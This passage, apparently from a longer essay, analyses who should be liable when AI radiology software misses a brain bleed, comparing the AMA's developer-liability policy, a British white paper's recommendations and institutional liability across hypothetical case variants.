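### Liability for autonomous systems

There is more agreement about software that works without a physician. Under its standing policy on AI, the AMA wants oversight to depend on the risk of harm and the level of automation, among other factors. It also asks developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. No radiologist opened the scan in variant (d), so this approach would settle that case in the patient's favour, at least if the hospital had used the system correctly. Developer liability could not weaken a radiologist's reason to check the output,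 because no radiologist is involved, and it gives the developer a strong reason to find its own errors.

If developers pay for the errors of autonomous software and physicians pay for those of assistive software, a developer can avoid most of the cost by requiring a physician's signature. A product that drafts reports and gets a five-second approval on each would count as assistive, although it differs from an autonomous one mainly in who pays. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by defining autonomy according to what the physician realistically does, using evidence such as reading times and the share of drafts approved unchanged. Developers would dislike that rule because they can't control how quickly their customers work. But they advertise the time their products save, and a company that promises fast approval has weak grounds to object when doctors approve drafts quickly.

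### The British recommendations

The British proposals deal more with what the software displays. In 2025 the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and its partners published *Avoiding the AI 'off-switch'*, a white paper supported by the Medical Protection Society's research foundation. The paper recommends that AI tools give clinicians information rather than recommendations, and that Britain revise product liability for AI before allowing tools to make recommendations. It also recommends that AI companies provide enough training and information for clinicians to be comfortable accepting responsibility for using a tool.

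The first recommendation is meant to remove premise 2 by returning control to the clinician, who would still have a reason to check the output because they would still have to reach a conclusion. For a bleed detector, however, the difference between information and a recommendation may be slight. The software could show a 2% probability of bleeding instead of a clean result, but a radiologist might find that just as reassuring, as the NHS readers may have found low suspicion scores. The change also wouldn't address compensation, so the second recommendation is needed too.

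Medical Protection asks for less than the AMA does, since it would leave both the radiologist and the developer liable to the patient. The radiologist would still have a reason to check the AI's output, and the patient could also sue the developer. The proposal would remove the developer's protection from liability without protecting the doctor, and a patients' lawyer would find it much easier to support than the AMA's November policy. Its weakness is that the radiologist would still be easier to sue, so the developer would pay its share only if the patient or the radiologist's insurer made the effort to pursue it.

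### Two proposals and the missed bleed

In variant (b) of the case of the woman of seventy, the bleed was visible, and the radiologist looked at every slice but missed it after seeing the software's clean result. Under the AMA's shield, she can't sue the radiologist, because they used the software as intended. She can bring a claim against the developer, which will reply that it disclosed that its detector misses one bleed in ten. She may therefore receive nothing for an injury that today's law would probably have compensated, unless the law also makes the developer pay for such misses or she can show that the hospital required the software and is therefore responsible for the error under institutional liability.

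Under institutional liability, the patient sues the hospital. She still has to show that a competent reader would have found the bleed, but her lawyer needs only an expert who can point to it. If she wins, the hospital pays and may then try to recover the money from the developer, and it has better access to the software's records than she would have had. The radiologist is not a defendant, though colleagues may still review the reading. If the bleed was too faint for most radiologists to see, she loses under both proposals, because she must still prove fault against the hospital or radiologist.

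In variant (c), the radiologist hardly needs the shield, since they read the scan correctly. The useful part of the AMA's policy is the rule on required products. Under that rule, the hospital would be liable for the triage software's failure to flag her scan, because it had imposed the software on everyone who used the worklist. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry about this kind of triage error, in which a system gets the seriousness of a case wrong without the attending doctor knowing.

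Institutional liability would also make the hospital the defendant, but the patient's claim would be simpler because she wouldn't have to show that the hospital had required anything. It would cover delays caused by understaffing as well, which she couldn't easily distinguish from delays caused by the software.

The patient could still lose on causation. Under the traditional rule, she recovers nothing from any defendant unless the delay more likely than not caused her injury. Some American states allow patients to recover damages for the lost chance of a better result. On the earlier figures, a court that awarded damages in proportion to that lost chance might give her 38% of her losses.
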